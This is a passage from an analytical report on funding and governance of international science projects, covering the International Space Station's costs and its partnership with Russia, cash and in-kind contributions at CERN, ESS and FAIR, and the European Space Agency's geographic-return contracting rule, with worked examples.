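The shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. NASA grounded the other shuttles, and GAO's *Space Station* (2003) warned that this put the station's immediate future in doubt. Only the shuttle could carry most of the remaining parts, so assembly stopped for almost four years. Russian Soyuz and Progress craft kept the station running with a crew of two.

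Assembly ended in July 2011. The finished station was 357 feet long, compared with 493 feet in early plans.

Published totals differ mostly because they cover different things. Only the last row of the table includes the partners' spending.

| Date | Cost | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | $8 billion in 1984 dollars | American hardware and development |
| 1991 | $38.3 billion | The same, plus shuttle flights, ground facilities, staff and operations during assembly |
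| 1993 | $17.4 billion | Development from 1994 to completion |
| 1995 | $93.9 billion | American costs since 1985, including 85 shuttle flights and ten years of operation |
| 2001 | About $30 billion | Development from 1994 to completion |
| 2014 | $74.4 billion | American spending through fiscal year 2013, including operations, research and 37 shuttle flights |
| 2014 | More than $100 billion | The same, plus the partners' contributions |

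The 2014 figures come from the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Extending the Operational Life of the International Space Station Until 2024* (2014), except for the total with partners, which comes from Spaceflight Now. The inspector general compares the $74.4 billion with the $17.4 billion estimate, which greatly overstates the overrun because the estimate did not include shuttle flights or years of operation. A fairer comparison is the growth from $17.4 billion to $30 billion, a 72% increase that occurred while NASA was cutting back the station.

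The price assigned to each shuttle flight matters almost as much. The inspector general's total includes $30.7 billion for 37 flights, or about $830 million each. In 1999 NASA wanted to count only $84 million per flight, the cost of adding one more to the schedule. That method would put the flights at about $3 billion and reduce the total to $47 billion. It would be reasonable if the shuttles had been flying anyway, but after Columbia they flew almost entirely to finish the station, so the average cost is the better choice, at least for those years.

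NASA's advertised operating cost left out just as much. GAO's separate report on operations, *Space Station* (1999), found that the official $1.3 billion a year excluded more than $2.5 billion in other parts of NASA's budget, again mainly for shuttle flights. Together these come to about $3.8 billion a year, close to the $4.1 billion a year that the NASA Office of Inspector General (2024) gives for 2023 and 2024, before adjusting for inflation.

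### Did Russia save the station or make it more expensive?

Russia's entry made the station more expensive to build. GAO estimated the added cost at $1.8 billion before problems with the Zvezda module made backups necessary and contributed to delays. By 1998, completion had slipped by 18 months, at a cost of more than $2 billion, and GAO blamed this partly on Russia.

But most of the overrun had causes other than Russia. The inspector general attributed it mainly to the station's technical complexity, changes in federal funding priorities and the two shuttle accidents. In 1999 Boeing, the main American contractor, expected to overrun by $986 million, nearly as much as the cost of guarding against Russian failure.

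The claim that Russia saved the station in Congress is plausible but hard to test. The House came within one vote of cancelling the station in June 1993. A year later, after Russia had joined, it voted 278 to 155 to keep it. Russia's participation gave members who did not care about space research a foreign policy reason to support the station. But members had also been offered a new, cheaper design, so Russia's participation cannot explain the whole change in the vote.

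The claim that Russia saved the station after the Columbia accident is much stronger. Without Soyuz and Progress, the partners would probably have had to leave it empty for more than two years. Under Alpha, NASA had planned to buy Soyuz capsules without making Russia a partner, but Alpha's orbit was inclined 28.8 degrees to the equator, which Russian rockets could not practically reach from their launch site in Kazakhstan. After Russia joined, the partners changed the inclination to 51.6 degrees. GAO counted this as a cost in 1994 because it reduced what each shuttle could carry by about six tonnes. In 2003, crews could still reach the station after the accident because of this change.

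Russia's entry therefore did little to save money, which had been NASA's main argument for it to Congress, but it did give the station a second means of transport.

### Crimea, Ukraine and the price of a seat

NASA retired the shuttle in 2011 and had no replacement until SpaceX's Dragon first carried astronauts in May 2020. For nine years Soyuz was the only way to send people to the station, which left the partners without a backup. A seat cost NASA $70.7 million in fiscal year 2016 and about $90 million by 2020.

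Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. NASA suspended most contact with the Russian government but exempted the station. Dmitry Rogozin, the Russian deputy prime minister responsible for space, suggested that the Americans could use a trampoline to reach the station. In May he said that Russia would not stay beyond 2020, although the United States wanted to continue until 2024. In 2015 Russia agreed to stay until 2024.

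Much the same thing happened after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Rogozin, by then head of the Russian space agency Roscosmos, asked who would stop the station from falling on the United States or Europe if cooperation ended. In July his successor, Yuri Borisov, told President Putin that Russia would leave "after 2024", without giving a date. Russia never gave the formal notice the treaty requires, and in April 2023 it agreed to stay until 2028.

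Both sides showed this restraint mainly because neither could easily run the station alone. Russian engines raise the orbit, which slowly decays. The American part supplies much of the Russian part's electricity and uses large gyroscopes to keep the station pointing the right way, but Russian thrusters are needed when the gyroscopes reach their limit. Russia would also have had nowhere else to send its cosmonauts. In 2022 ESA broke off a joint Mars mission with Russia but kept working with it on the station, which suggests that technical dependence did more than goodwill to hold the partnership together.

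In 2022 NASA and Roscosmos began exchanging seats without payment. An American flies on each Soyuz and a Russian on each American crew flight, so that if one vehicle is grounded, the station will still have someone trained to run the American part and someone trained to run the Russian part.

The propulsion module that NASA cancelled in 2001, estimated to cost $540 million, would have made it less dependent on Russia by giving it its own way to raise the station's orbit. Cancelling it looked sensible when Zvezda was working and money was short, but NASA had no proven substitute for Russian propulsion when Rogozin made his threats in 2022. It has since used American cargo ships to raise the orbit. This makes a Russian departure easier to survive, but it also weakens one of the reasons for both sides to stay.

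### China builds its own station

China has never been a partner in the station. Since 2011 a clause in NASA's funding law, the Wolf Amendment, has barred the agency from working directly with China's government or Chinese companies without special permission. The amendment's supporters worried about spying, the transfer of technology with military uses, and human rights.

China launched the first module of its own station, Tiangong, in 2021 and finished it the next year. The American policy protected some technology, but the United States gave up whatever influence it would have had over China's plans as a partner. The policy is less clearly responsible for creating a rival, because China had been working towards its own station since the 1990s and might well have built one anyway.

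In March 2026 the US Senate's commerce committee approved a bill to postpone the International Space Station's retirement from 2030 to 30 September 2032. The committee wanted to avoid "ceding leadership to China before commercial stations are ready", according to the Space.com article *Congress wants the International Space Station to keep flying until 2032*.

### Retiring the station

The partners have postponed the end of the station several times. The first modules had a design life of 15 years, and the oldest will be almost 34 years old if the station lasts until the Senate committee's date. In 2014 the United States announced an extension to 2024, and in 2022 it announced another to 2030. Europe, Japan and Canada have agreed to 2030, but Russia has committed only to 2028.

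NASA plans to rent space on private stations after the International Space Station retires. Their builders say they will be ready before 2030, but the Senate bill would forbid NASA to start the transition until at least one of them can take over. This would protect against a gap, but if they are all late, NASA would have to keep paying about $4 billion a year for the old station.

The station's age may determine whether its operation can be extended to 2032. Air has been leaking since 2019 from a tunnel in Zvezda, the module at the centre of the Russian part. In June 2026 NASA's astronauts briefly took shelter as leaks worsened (Turner, 2026, *NASA astronauts briefly shelter in 'safe haven' procedure following worsening leaks*). An extension will be difficult if Zvezda cannot hold air.

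The partners also have to bring the station down safely. GAO's 1995 and 1998 estimates listed the cost of disposal as "unavailable". NASA at first expected to use several Russian Progress ships, then decided it needed a more capable vehicle. In June 2024 it gave SpaceX a contract worth up to $843 million to build one, according to Space Daily's *SpaceX won a NASA contract worth up to $843 million* (2026). The price does not include the launch. Using this vehicle to push the station into the Pacific will remove one more reason for NASA to depend on Russia.

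### The Lunar Gateway

NASA meant to continue the partnership, without Russia, on the Lunar Gateway, a small station that would orbit the Moon. ESA was to supply a living module and a refuelling module, Japan life-support equipment, and Canada a robotic arm. The United Arab Emirates later offered an airlock. As on the International Space Station, the partners would receive astronaut flights in return. Canada's arm helped earn a Canadian a place on Artemis II, NASA's first crewed flight around the Moon since the Apollo programme.

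In May 2025 the White House proposed cancelling Gateway. Congress funded it that July with $2.6 billion, but in March 2026 NASA said it would pause the project in its current form and build a base on the Moon's surface instead. NASA promised to reuse equipment where possible and to find a role for its partners' commitments.

This leaves the partners in a weak position. A robotic arm or a life-support system may be adaptable, but ESA's living module was designed to float in orbit, and converting it for use on the Moon's surface would require substantial new engineering. The partners cannot outvote NASA, and they have no cash payment to withhold. Their best leverage in the programme is the European service module, which each Orion capsule needs to fly.

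## Choosing between money and components: CERN, the European Spallation Source and FAIR

The space station's partners compensate one another mostly with hardware and services, and ITER's members contribute mostly components. CERN's members pay cash, which the laboratory used to build most of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). The European Spallation Source (ESS) receives more than a third of its construction value in kind. Germany provides most of the money for FAIR, a company whose foreign shareholders contribute partly in components.

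| | LHC | ESS | FAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier cost | CHF 2.6 billion, price year not stated | €1,843 million in January 2013 prices | €1.4 billion in 2005 prices |
| Later increase | CHF 850 million, including experiments and computing | €550 million, price year not stated | At least €518 million from Germany and Hesse; total unknown |
| Planned start | 2005 | First neutrons in 2019 | Completion in 2018 |
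| Actual or expected start | September 2008 | First neutrons in January 2027 | Still under construction at the end of 2025 |
| In-kind share | Small, from non-members | About 38% | Partners' real costs unknown |

CERN's project relied most on cash and had the shortest delay. This is weak evidence that cash reduces delays, because CERN was an experienced laboratory with a tunnel already dug, while ESS was a new organisation on an empty site.

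### The LHC and the crisis of 2001

CERN designs its accelerators, invites bids and signs the contracts itself, under rules that spread some of the work among its members. The non-members that supplied parts for the LHC had to fit them to CERN's design.

Most overruns therefore appear in CERN's own accounts. In September 2001, a review of the cost to completion found that CERN needed another CHF 850 million for the LHC and its experiments, according to CERN Courier (2002). *CERN Grapples with LHC Cost Hike* (Physics Today, 2001) reports that CERN blamed the lack of contingency in the original CHF 2.6 billion budget.

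The increase was 33% of that budget, but it covered more than the accelerator. Computing needed an extra CHF 120 million, according to Swissinfo's *Cost of super accelerator explodes*. An unsigned blog post, *Cost* (2008), puts the accelerator's own increase at about CHF 480 million, or 18%, including CHF 180 million for the superconducting magnets. Physics World reported a 20% rise to CHF 3.7 billion, which implies a starting figure of about CHF 3.1 billion.

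CERN's Council approved the magnet contract anyway. It also commissioned an external review under Robert Aymar, who was then running ITER, while five internal task forces looked for savings. The reviewers praised the staff and blamed the managers, according to Physics Today's *Recipe for LHC Success*. They asked for contingency, detailed spending records and clearer responsibilities for managers. They also told CERN to cut other research, and called the cuts "the price to pay for the future possession of this powerful tool".

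Most of the extra money came from CERN's existing budget. CERN Courier's *Committee affirms LHC as global priority* (2002) describes how the recovery plan reduced research at the older accelerators. CERN also took out a loan, which it would have to repay from later budgets. The LHC therefore left less money for physicists who wanted to use other machines and for future users of the laboratory.

This was a reasonable solution, but few projects could copy it. CERN had a steady income and other programmes to cut. ITER has only one machine, so its managers can find money only by postponing parts of it or asking the members for more.

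The LHC started on 10 September 2008 and broke down the same month. CERN expected the repairs to cost $21 million and last until the following summer (Strickland, 2008, *LHC's Repairs Will Cost More and Take Even Longer Than Hoped*). Because CERN owned the machine, it could begin repairs without first negotiating which member should do the work.

### Detectors with their own budgets

The LHC's detectors, the large instruments that record the collisions, are built and paid for differently. Universities and laboratories form a collaboration to build each one, and their national funding agencies pay for it, with a contribution from CERN.

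Minutes of CERN's *14th Meeting of the CMS Resource Review Board* (2002) describe the arrangements for one detector, the Compact Muon Solenoid. The collaboration had its own accounts, construction budget and operating budget. A memorandum of understanding covered maintenance and operation. The funding agencies reviewed all of these on a separate board chaired by a CERN official.

The division makes sense because a detector and an accelerator have relatively few points of contact. A collaboration can redesign the inside of its detector without involving CERN's Council, and a country can help build a detector without joining CERN. An accelerator's magnets would be much harder to hand to independent collaborations, because the magnets all have to work together on the same beam. The funding is not completely separate, though, since CERN's extra CHF 850 million included money for the experiments.

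### How ESS turns a pledge into credit

ESS will fire protons at a spinning tungsten wheel to release neutrons, which researchers will use to study materials. The statutes in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2015/1478* (2015) cap its construction cost at €1,843 million in January 2013 prices. The eleven founding members pledged €1,507 million of this. The other 18% depended on countries that had not yet joined, although construction had begun in 2014.

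The hosts, Sweden and Denmark, agreed to cover 47.5% of the construction cost, about 97% of it in cash, according to an ESS presentation. The other members cover 52.5%, about 70% of it in kind. This division is sensible because the site needs cash for concrete and staff, while institutes elsewhere already know how to build instruments and accelerator parts.

An agreed price list, the cost book of March 2013, sets the value of each part. Slides by ESS (2017) set out the steps:

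1. ESS divides its plan into work packages, and institutes in the member countries say which ones they want.
2. ESS and an institute negotiate a contract with a technical annex.
3. An in-kind review committee examines the proposal, and the Council approves it.
4. The institute designs and makes the part while ESS follows its progress.
5. ESS tests the delivered part and takes ownership, and the institute's country receives the credit.

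### A €10 million part that costs €16 million

If an institute spends €16 million on a part that the cost book values at €10 million, its country receives €10 million of credit, and the institute or its ministry has to cover the other €6 million. Under the statutes, the institute is responsible for the whole cost, including any exchange-rate losses. If CERN bought the same part, the extra €6 million would come from the common budget, and a member that contributes 10% of that budget would pay €0.6 million of it.

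Inflation may account for some of the €6 million. If prices have risen by 25% since 2013, the credit is worth €12.5 million in today's money and the real overrun is €3.5 million. ESS can also adjust the credit for agreed changes to the work.

The institute now has a strong reason to control its costs, as ITER's domestic agencies do. But fixed credits also affect which parts institutes choose. Suppose the cost book values two parts at €10 million each, but one costs €4 million and the other €16 million. The book's total is correct, but an institute that knows the actual costs will volunteer for the cheaper part. If nobody takes the expensive one, ESS has to buy it for €16 million from a common budget that allowed €10 million.

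The institute also has too little reason to hurry. Suppose it could deliver a part six months earlier by spending €1 million on extra shifts, and each month of waiting costs ESS €0.5 million in idle installation crews. The extra shifts would save the project €3 million. But the institute would pay the full €1 million, and a country that funds 10% of the common budget would save only €0.3 million. Without a penalty for lateness or a bonus for speed, the part will probably arrive late.

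Giving credit only after acceptance encourages countries to finish parts. Suppose an institute has spent €10 million on a part and needs another €6 million to finish it. Finishing is worthwhile because its country will then receive the full €10 million of credit. If the country had already received €7 million of credit at earlier milestones, as it could under ITER's system, spending the last €6 million would earn only €3 million more. A ministry short of money might then let the work fall behind schedule.

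### Higher costs and a smaller ESS

In July 2017 ESS was at least €150 million over budget because of higher prices for concrete, steel, staff and earthquake insurance, according to Science|Business' *Spiralling bill for huge EU research neutron project sees schedule slip* (2017). This was the project's first large overrun, and it had little to do with in-kind parts. Managers planned to begin experiments in 2023 at a beam power of 2 megawatts instead of 5, and to look for ways to reach full power later.

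In December 2021 the ESS Council approved a new plan that added two years to the schedule. A year later the members confirmed their contributions to another €550 million, subject to national ratification, as ESS's *Council confirms important step towards funding of the additional costs* reports. ESS mainly blamed the pandemic and technical problems.

Raising the cost cap requires 90% of the votes at the meeting and no vote against. Votes are proportional to contributions, so a member with a 9% share, like that of an ordinary ITER partner, could abstain without blocking the increase. ITER's founders should have adopted this rule, because it lets a government that strongly objects block an increase without letting a slow finance ministry stop the project.

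The €550 million is 30% of the original cap, but that percentage understates the overrun because ESS also shrank. The 2015 plan was for a 5-megawatt facility with 22 instruments, 16 of them paid for from the construction budget. The current plan has 15 instruments and an accelerator capable of at least 2 megawatts. By the end of the construction project, ESS aims to demonstrate about 0.5 megawatts, a tenth of the original target, and to have six or seven instruments ready for users (Fragneto, 2026, *European Spallation Source update*).

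### Faulty parts and a frozen moderator

Before confirming the extra money in 2022, the Council devoted an entire session to the quality of components and how well they fitted together. ESS and its partners agreed to bring in more expertise in Lund and at the institutes. This was useful, but it came more than seven years after the statutes.

Deliveries have also taken a long time. No member had delivered all its in-kind parts until Estonia did in November 2025, according to the University of Tartu's *Estonia is the first country to fully deliver its in-kind contribution* (2025). Estonia's total pledge of €4.6 million was the smallest of any founding member.

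In the same month, the site's voltage dropped to about 80% of normal for roughly an eighth of a second. According to Milas (2026), a pump stopped and cooling water froze inside the moderator, which slows neutrons to useful speeds. Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research centre, had supplied the moderator in kind, and it reached the site in 2022.

The plan already included a second moderator to eventually replace the first. ESS and Jülich decided to concentrate on finishing it, according to ESS's *On the Road to Science* (2026). Meanwhile, ESS continued to test the accelerator and install instruments. This was a good response, and having already planned a replacement probably saved a lot of time. A power dip could equally have damaged a part ESS had bought with cash.

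The repair shows how one delivery can determine a whole project's schedule. According to Fragneto, the second moderator is due on 15 October 2026, and that date determines when the beam can reach the target, now planned for 27 January 2027. In October 2023, ESS (2023) expected the beam to reach the target in May 2025. By mid-2025, before the accident, the forecast had already slipped to February 2026.

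The rest of the facility is in better shape. The accelerator finished its second round of tests in July 2026, and ESS (2026) still expects the first neutrons in early 2027. Three of the 15 instruments are ready, according to IFE (2026), a Norwegian institute that helped build one of them. ESS plans to admit users in early 2028 with seven to ten instruments.

### FAIR: a company that cannot state its full cost

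FAIR will produce beams of ions and antiprotons next to GSI, a German laboratory in Darmstadt. The German research ministry pays most of the cost, and the state of Hesse and nine foreign partners share the rest. The company building FAIR receives the grants.

The problems began with the buildings. Planning for them almost stopped in 2014, and the company could no longer meet the 2018 completion date or the building budget of €493 million in 2005 prices. The federal audit office (Bundesrechnungshof) devoted its *Bericht an den Haushaltsausschuss des Deutschen Bundestages* (2015) to the problem.

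Foreign components make the total cost hard to establish. In an answer published by the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, the government said it could give the total only in 2005 prices because it did not know what the partners' in-kind parts had actually cost. A legislature that pays most of the cost should have that figure. Fixed credits protect Germany from paying for overruns on a partner's components, but they also give it no warning that the partner may be running out of money.

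When FAIR ran short of money, the German federal government and the state of Hesse offered another €518.2 million for a first stage called "First Science". The research minister said this would prevent a halt to construction, according to the Deutscher Bundestag. Germany could act without waiting for every shareholder to pay, which is an advantage over ITER's system. But the other shareholders know Germany is unlikely to abandon a half-built accelerator on its own territory, so they have less reason to contribute. Russia's suspension had put that founding partner's share in doubt before Germany made the offer.

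At the end of 2025, FAIR GmbH's accounts still listed buildings, accelerator parts and experiments as under construction. In February 2026, a fire at GSI burned for more than 24 hours. It was caused by a faulty cabinet in the high-voltage supply for GSI's linear accelerator, according to Müger's (2026) parliamentary question, *Großbrand am GSI Helmholtzzentrum für Schwerionenforschung Darmstadt*. FAIR needs GSI's accelerators to feed its own, so serious damage at GSI could delay FAIR further.

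### Better rules for in-kind parts

Auditors and reviewers have mostly asked for better information and clearer responsibility. CERN's reviewers wanted detailed spending records. Hesse's state audit office, the Hessischer Rechnungshof, wants simpler and more standard decisions and reporting for FAIR (*Bemerkungen 2024*, 2026). ESS has changed its accounts to treat in-kind contributions more like cash, according to *Accounting of In-kind Contributions in European Research Infrastructure Consortia (ERICs)*. That makes contributions easier to compare, but if the accounts still use cost-book values, they will not show what the institutes spent. Founders should require each member to report its real costs, even if these do not affect its credit.

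The first contracts should include common quality rules, because without them an institute can deliver a component that satisfies its own inspectors but that the central team cannot install. In its slides, ESS (2024) calls for every agreement to include technical requirements, compliance with European directives, harmonised standards and a quality plan, and for experts from both sides to follow the work.

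Founders should also set a minimum cash share. ESS's members outside the host countries pay about 30% in cash on average, which would be a reasonable floor for each of them. Integration, installation and contingency need cash that the central organisation can reallocate, and a member that contributes only components leaves those costs to the others.

The central organisation should have the right to buy a late part elsewhere and charge the member for it. A contract could allow this after a missed milestone, before the delay holds up other work. For a magnet or a pump that several firms can make, the threat alone may be enough to get the part delivered. This right would have helped little with the ESS moderator, because a new supplier would have had to learn how to build it. For such parts, ordering a spare early is better protection.

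### When each model works

Cash contributions work best when the central organisation has good designers and a reliable income, and when members trust it to place contracts fairly. The organisation also needs an up-to-date estimate of the cost to completion. CERN approved the LHC about six years before it discovered how much more money it needed. A budget without contingency is an early warning sign, and so is balancing each year's accounts by postponing other work.

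In-kind contributions can work well when the design is nearly finished and the parts have simple interfaces, as many of ESS's instruments do. Warning signs for founders include packages that nobody volunteers for, acceptance tests that keep finding the same faults, and managers cutting instruments to stay within the budget. The unpledged share of the cost is also worth checking, and at ESS it was visible in the statutes.

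A company like FAIR suits a group in which one government wants the facility enough to cover the others' shortfalls and can afford to. That government should set a spending limit before construction starts, because it will have much less bargaining power once the buildings are half finished. It also needs a total cost in current prices to know how close it is to that limit.

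## Returning contracts to the countries that pay: the European Space Agency

ESA's members pay mostly in cash and the agency signs the contracts, as at CERN. But each member expects its firms to receive work in proportion to what it pays, much as ITER's members expect to build their share of the reactor. This rule is called geographic return, or geo-return.

### Mandatory and optional funding

According to ESA, about 20% of its members' money pays for mandatory activities, mainly the science programme. Each member's share of this depends on the size of its economy. The other 80% goes to optional programmes, such as launchers and Earth observation, and each government chooses how much to put into each one. Outside bodies, above all the EU, also pay ESA to manage projects for them under separate agreements.

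Ministers normally meet every three years to pledge funding. In November 2025 they promised €22.3 billion, which ESA (2025) puts at 31% more than in 2022, or 17% more after inflation. Germany provides 23% of members' contributions, and France and Italy 16% each, according to Science|Business' *ESA members agree €22 billion three-year budget*.

Optional funding lets governments pay for the programmes that interest them. ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at the CM25* (2025) shows Hungary providing 3% of the pledges for exploration but only 0.25% of those for FutureEO, a large Earth observation programme. Spain pays the full €325 million for another observation project.

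However, the total that governments pledge to a programme may not match what ESA needs. They pledged €2,976 million to its exploration programme against a planned €3,773 million, a shortfall of 21%, but offered €167 million for the first phase of a new observation programme that needed €100 million. ESA can't move the surplus to exploration unless the governments concerned approve.

### How ESA calculates the return

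The ESA Convention, the agency's founding treaty, makes industrial policy one of ESA's purposes (FCDO, 1981). It requires ESA to use free competitive bidding except where this conflicts with the policy's other aims, according to ESA's *Industrial policy and geographical distribution*. One of those aims is equitable participation by all members.

JAXA's *Annex V*, a copy of the Convention's rules on industrial policy, gives the formula:

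Return coefficient = a member's share of the value of all contracts ÷ its share of all contributions

A member that pays 10% of the contributions and wins 9% of the contracts has a return coefficient of 0.9, against an ideal of 1. Before calculating the coefficient, ESA weights the value of each contract by its technological interest, so a euro of routine work can count for less than a euro of advanced engineering.

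Both sets of shares add up to 100%, so if one member has a deficit, at least one other must have a surplus. European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”* reports that all members get a return between 0.9 and 0.95 over five years. That range cannot refer to the coefficient in the treaty, because the members can't all have a deficit. It may be a guaranteed minimum, or the value of contracts divided by contributions before ESA deducts its own running costs.

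Annex V requires ESA to calculate the coefficients every quarter and review them formally every three years. The minimum for the first three years was 0.8. The Council of member governments may raise the minimum but never set it below 0.8. If a member falls below the minimum, the Director General must propose ways to correct the deficit within a year under the normal contract rules. If that fails, the Director General must propose measures that override those rules.

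ESA also calculates the return for each programme, and a surplus in one cannot make up for a deficit in another. This becomes awkward when a small programme has many funders. Digital Twin Earth, a computer model of the planet, has a budget of €86 million and 23 funders. Estonia and Ireland each pay €500,000 and can expect a matching amount of work.

### Redirecting one contract

Suppose ESA has three members, the Council has set the minimum coefficient at 0.9, and the agency has placed contracts worth €1,000 million, all with a weight of 1.

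| Member | Share of contributions | Contracts won | Return coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | €530 million | 1.06 |
| B | 30% | €310 million | 1.03 |
| C | 20% | €160 million | 0.80 |

ESA now has a year to correct C's deficit. Because the coefficient is cumulative, giving C's firms 20% of new contracts would not be enough. If ESA places another €200 million in contracts, C's firms need €56 million of that, or 28%, for C to reach a coefficient of 0.9.

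By the end of the year, ESA has placed €140 million in contracts, of which C's firms have won €20 million. The one remaining contract is for a radar. A firm in A offers to build it for €50 million with its usual suppliers. It could instead give €36 million of the work to a company in C, but would then charge €54 million because it would have to train the new supplier. A firm in C bids €60 million to do all the work itself.

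| Offer | Price | C's coefficient afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A's firm with its usual suppliers | €50 million | 0.76 |
| A's firm with €36 million of work in C | €54 million | 0.90 |
| C's firm | €60 million | 1.00 |

Without geo-return, ESA would choose the first offer. Under the rule, the cheapest acceptable offer is the second, which comes from the same firm with a different subcontractor and costs €4 million (8%) more. If C's part of the work were routine, with a weight of only 0.5, C's coefficient would reach just 0.84 and ESA would have to choose the third offer.

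Real bidders know about the rule in advance, because ESA tells them to consider nationality when choosing partners and its invitations often specify which countries' firms may bid. If ESA had restricted the radar contract to firms in C, it would have paid €60 million without seeing the €50 million offer, and nobody could have worked out from the bids what the rule cost.

### What members get for the extra cost

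ESA's governments like geo-return, and in a resolution published by ESA (2022) their ministers listed it among the features that had contributed to the agency's success. Like ITER's in-kind system, the rule makes it easier to get money from parliaments, because most of the money is spent in their own countries.

The amount of extra money the rule brings in is harder to estimate. The record pledges of 2025 are weak evidence of its effect, because governments made them during a war in Europe and while worried about depending on the United States. The EU, whose payments are not subject to ESA's return rule, provides 23.4% of the agency's €8.26 billion budget for 2026, according to Forrester (2026), in *ESA*. Governments will therefore fund space without a guaranteed return, at least through a seven-year EU budget they have already agreed on. But that budget also covers farming, roads and much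 else, so a country that wins few satellite contracts may receive more from other programmes.

The rule also helps firms in smaller countries win a first contract, which is difficult without a record in space. Swiss industry, for example, has made the nose cones of Ariane rockets for decades, and the Swiss company that now makes them also supplies American rockets. A UK government evaluation found that ESA membership also benefits firms without ESA contracts through spillovers. It credits the UK Space Agency with winning more contracts for Britain and reducing the country's deficit in returns.

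Not every protected supplier will become competitive. A firm that knows its country is owed work has less reason to cut its price, and a main contractor that wants to replace it may have to find another firm in the same country. The need to choose subcontractors by nationality is often blamed for manufacturing delays, according to Advanced Television's *ESA contemplates major rule change* (2024).

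### Ariane 6

Critics of geo-return most often cite Ariane 6, the rocket that ESA's ministers approved in December 2014 to replace Ariane 5 and compete with SpaceX.

| | Plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First launch | 2020 | July 2024 |
| Development cost | €2.4 billion for the main contract | About €4 billion for the whole programme |
| Public support for operating the rocket | None | Up to €340 million a year |

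The larger of the two development figures also covers the launch pad and other work outside the main contract, so the difference between them does not show an overrun. The support payments, which ESA's members agreed to in 2023, are a clearer sign of trouble, because Ariane 6 was meant to be cheap enough to do without them.

ArianeGroup, the main contractor for Ariane 6, uses more than 600 companies in 13 countries. France builds the main stage, Germany builds the upper stage, and France and Italy share the work on the boosters. Much of this division came from Ariane 5, so the governments knew which factories they wanted to protect before engineers had settled the new design. They were still bargaining in 2021, when France and Germany agreed to move assembly of the upper-stage engine from Normandy to southern Germany, while France kept the lead on a new reusable engine.

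ESA denied in January 2023 that geo-return was to blame for Ariane 6's delay (de Selding, 2023, *ESA relaxes prove-it-first requirement for small launchers*). The agency was defending its own rule, but delays to other rockets suggest that it was at least partly right. Japan's H3 and the American rockets Vulcan and New Glenn were also due to fly around 2020, but H3 first flew in 2023 and failed, Vulcan flew in 2024 and New Glenn in 2025. None of these programmes had to divide work among a dozen governments. Ariane 6 also lost time to the pandemic and to problems with its upper stage and launch pad, which could have happened in a national programme.

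Geo-return probably did more to raise the rocket's price than to delay its schedule. Each of the hundreds of suppliers needs its own managers, inspections and profit margin, and ArianeGroup could not simply move their work into one factory, whereas SpaceX makes most of its parts itself.

The division of work may also have made reusable rockets less attractive. Alain Charmeau, then head of ArianeGroup, said in 2018 that with ten guaranteed launches a year and a rocket that could fly ten times, his factories would build only one rocket a year. A company with a single owner would also have less to build, but fewer governments would complain about an idle factory. Europe's low number of launches also partly explains the decision against reusability, because a reusable rocket has to fly often to recover its development cost.

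### CERN lets firms match the lowest price

CERN's rule for spreading work among its members protects the budget better. The laboratory classifies each member as well or poorly balanced based on its calculated return. If the lowest bid comes from a well-balanced country, a firm from a poorly balanced one can still win if its bid is no more than 20% higher and it agrees to match the lowest price.

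Under this rule, C's firm, whose bid for the radar is exactly 20% above the lowest, could win the contract by cutting its price to €50 million. CERN would pay nothing extra. If the firm could not afford the cut, A's firm would keep the contract and C would stay in deficit.

The rule is unfair to A's firm, which made the best offer but could still lose. If this happened often, good firms might stop bidding. The rule also doesn't guarantee a member any contracts. CERN can manage without that guarantee because its members have to pay their contributions whatever their firms win. But ESA gets most of its money from optional pledges, so a disappointed government can pledge less next time.

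### Galileo under two sets of rules

Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, began as a joint programme in which ESA and the EU each paid half the development costs. EU ministers released their share in March 2002. ESA's members then argued until May 2003 over how much each country could contribute, and therefore how much work its firms would get.

After a planned partnership with private investors collapsed in 2007, the EU took over the funding of the Galileo satellite navigation system. ESA continued to run the purchasing for the European Commission, but under EU rules, which do not reserve work for particular countries. The EU divided the system into six packages and allowed no company to lead more than two. The main contractors had to put at least 40% of the work out to competition among firms outside their own groups.

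In 2010 OHB, a medium-sized German company, beat its much larger rival Astrium to the €566 million order for the first 14 operational satellites. It won an order for another eight in 2012. In 2021 OHB lost the competition for the next generation to Airbus and Thales Alenia Space. It sued, and an EU court dismissed the case two years later.

This is how competition should work, since a newcomer could win and later lose to someone else. But all three companies build their satellites in large countries. The subcontracting rule gives smaller firms a chance but doesn't guarantee work for small countries, so a government such as Estonia's might reasonably prefer ESA's system.

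Running one programme under two institutions has been awkward. In November 2022, ESA's ministers were still asking the Director General for an opinion on who should be the contracting authority for Galileo. *Building a European competitive edge in space* (2026), from the think tank CEPS, attributes unclear responsibility and slow purchasing to the overlap between the EU, ESA and national agencies. Abolishing geo-return would leave most of that overlap in place.

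### What economists have measured

Economists have studied the benefits of ESA contracts more than the cost of distributing them by country. In the 1980s, researchers at the University of Strasbourg interviewed ESA's contractors and estimated that each unit of contract value led to about three units of additional sales and savings. Like the survey of ITER's suppliers, the study relied on firms' judgments of their own gains. It also measured the total benefit of ESA's spending, which might have been greater if ESA had always chosen the best bidder.

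No generally accepted estimate exists of how much more ESA pays because of geo-return. ESA knows the price of a restricted tender, but usually not what the same work would have cost in an open one. It could find out by asking bidders on a few large contracts for two prices, one with the suppliers they would choose freely and one with the required nationalities. This would cost little and would show governments how much they are paying for geo-return.

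The claim that governments would contribute much less without geo-return is equally untested, since ESA has never tried to run all its programmes without it. Any confident figure for the costs or benefits of geo-return is a guess.

### The attempt to relax the rule

In November 2022, France, Germany and Italy issued a joint statement on launchers that proposed reconsidering how to distribute the work of building and operating rockets. The French economy ministry, according to *France, Germany and Italy sign agreement* (2022), said more bluntly that competitiveness required a change in the rules. That same month, all of ESA's ministers praised geo-return in their resolution.

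In a September 2024 report for the EU, Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, called for ESA to abolish geo-return, according to European Spaceflight's *EU Report Advocates for Scrapping ESA Geo-Return Policy*. He argued that Europe's launcher programmes had failed to keep up with new technology. In the passage quoted in European Spaceflight's *Discussions Underway to Relax Geo-Return for European Launcher Challenge*, he also blamed complex decision-making and the lack of a preference for European rockets, so the passage does not show how much harm geo-return did by itself.

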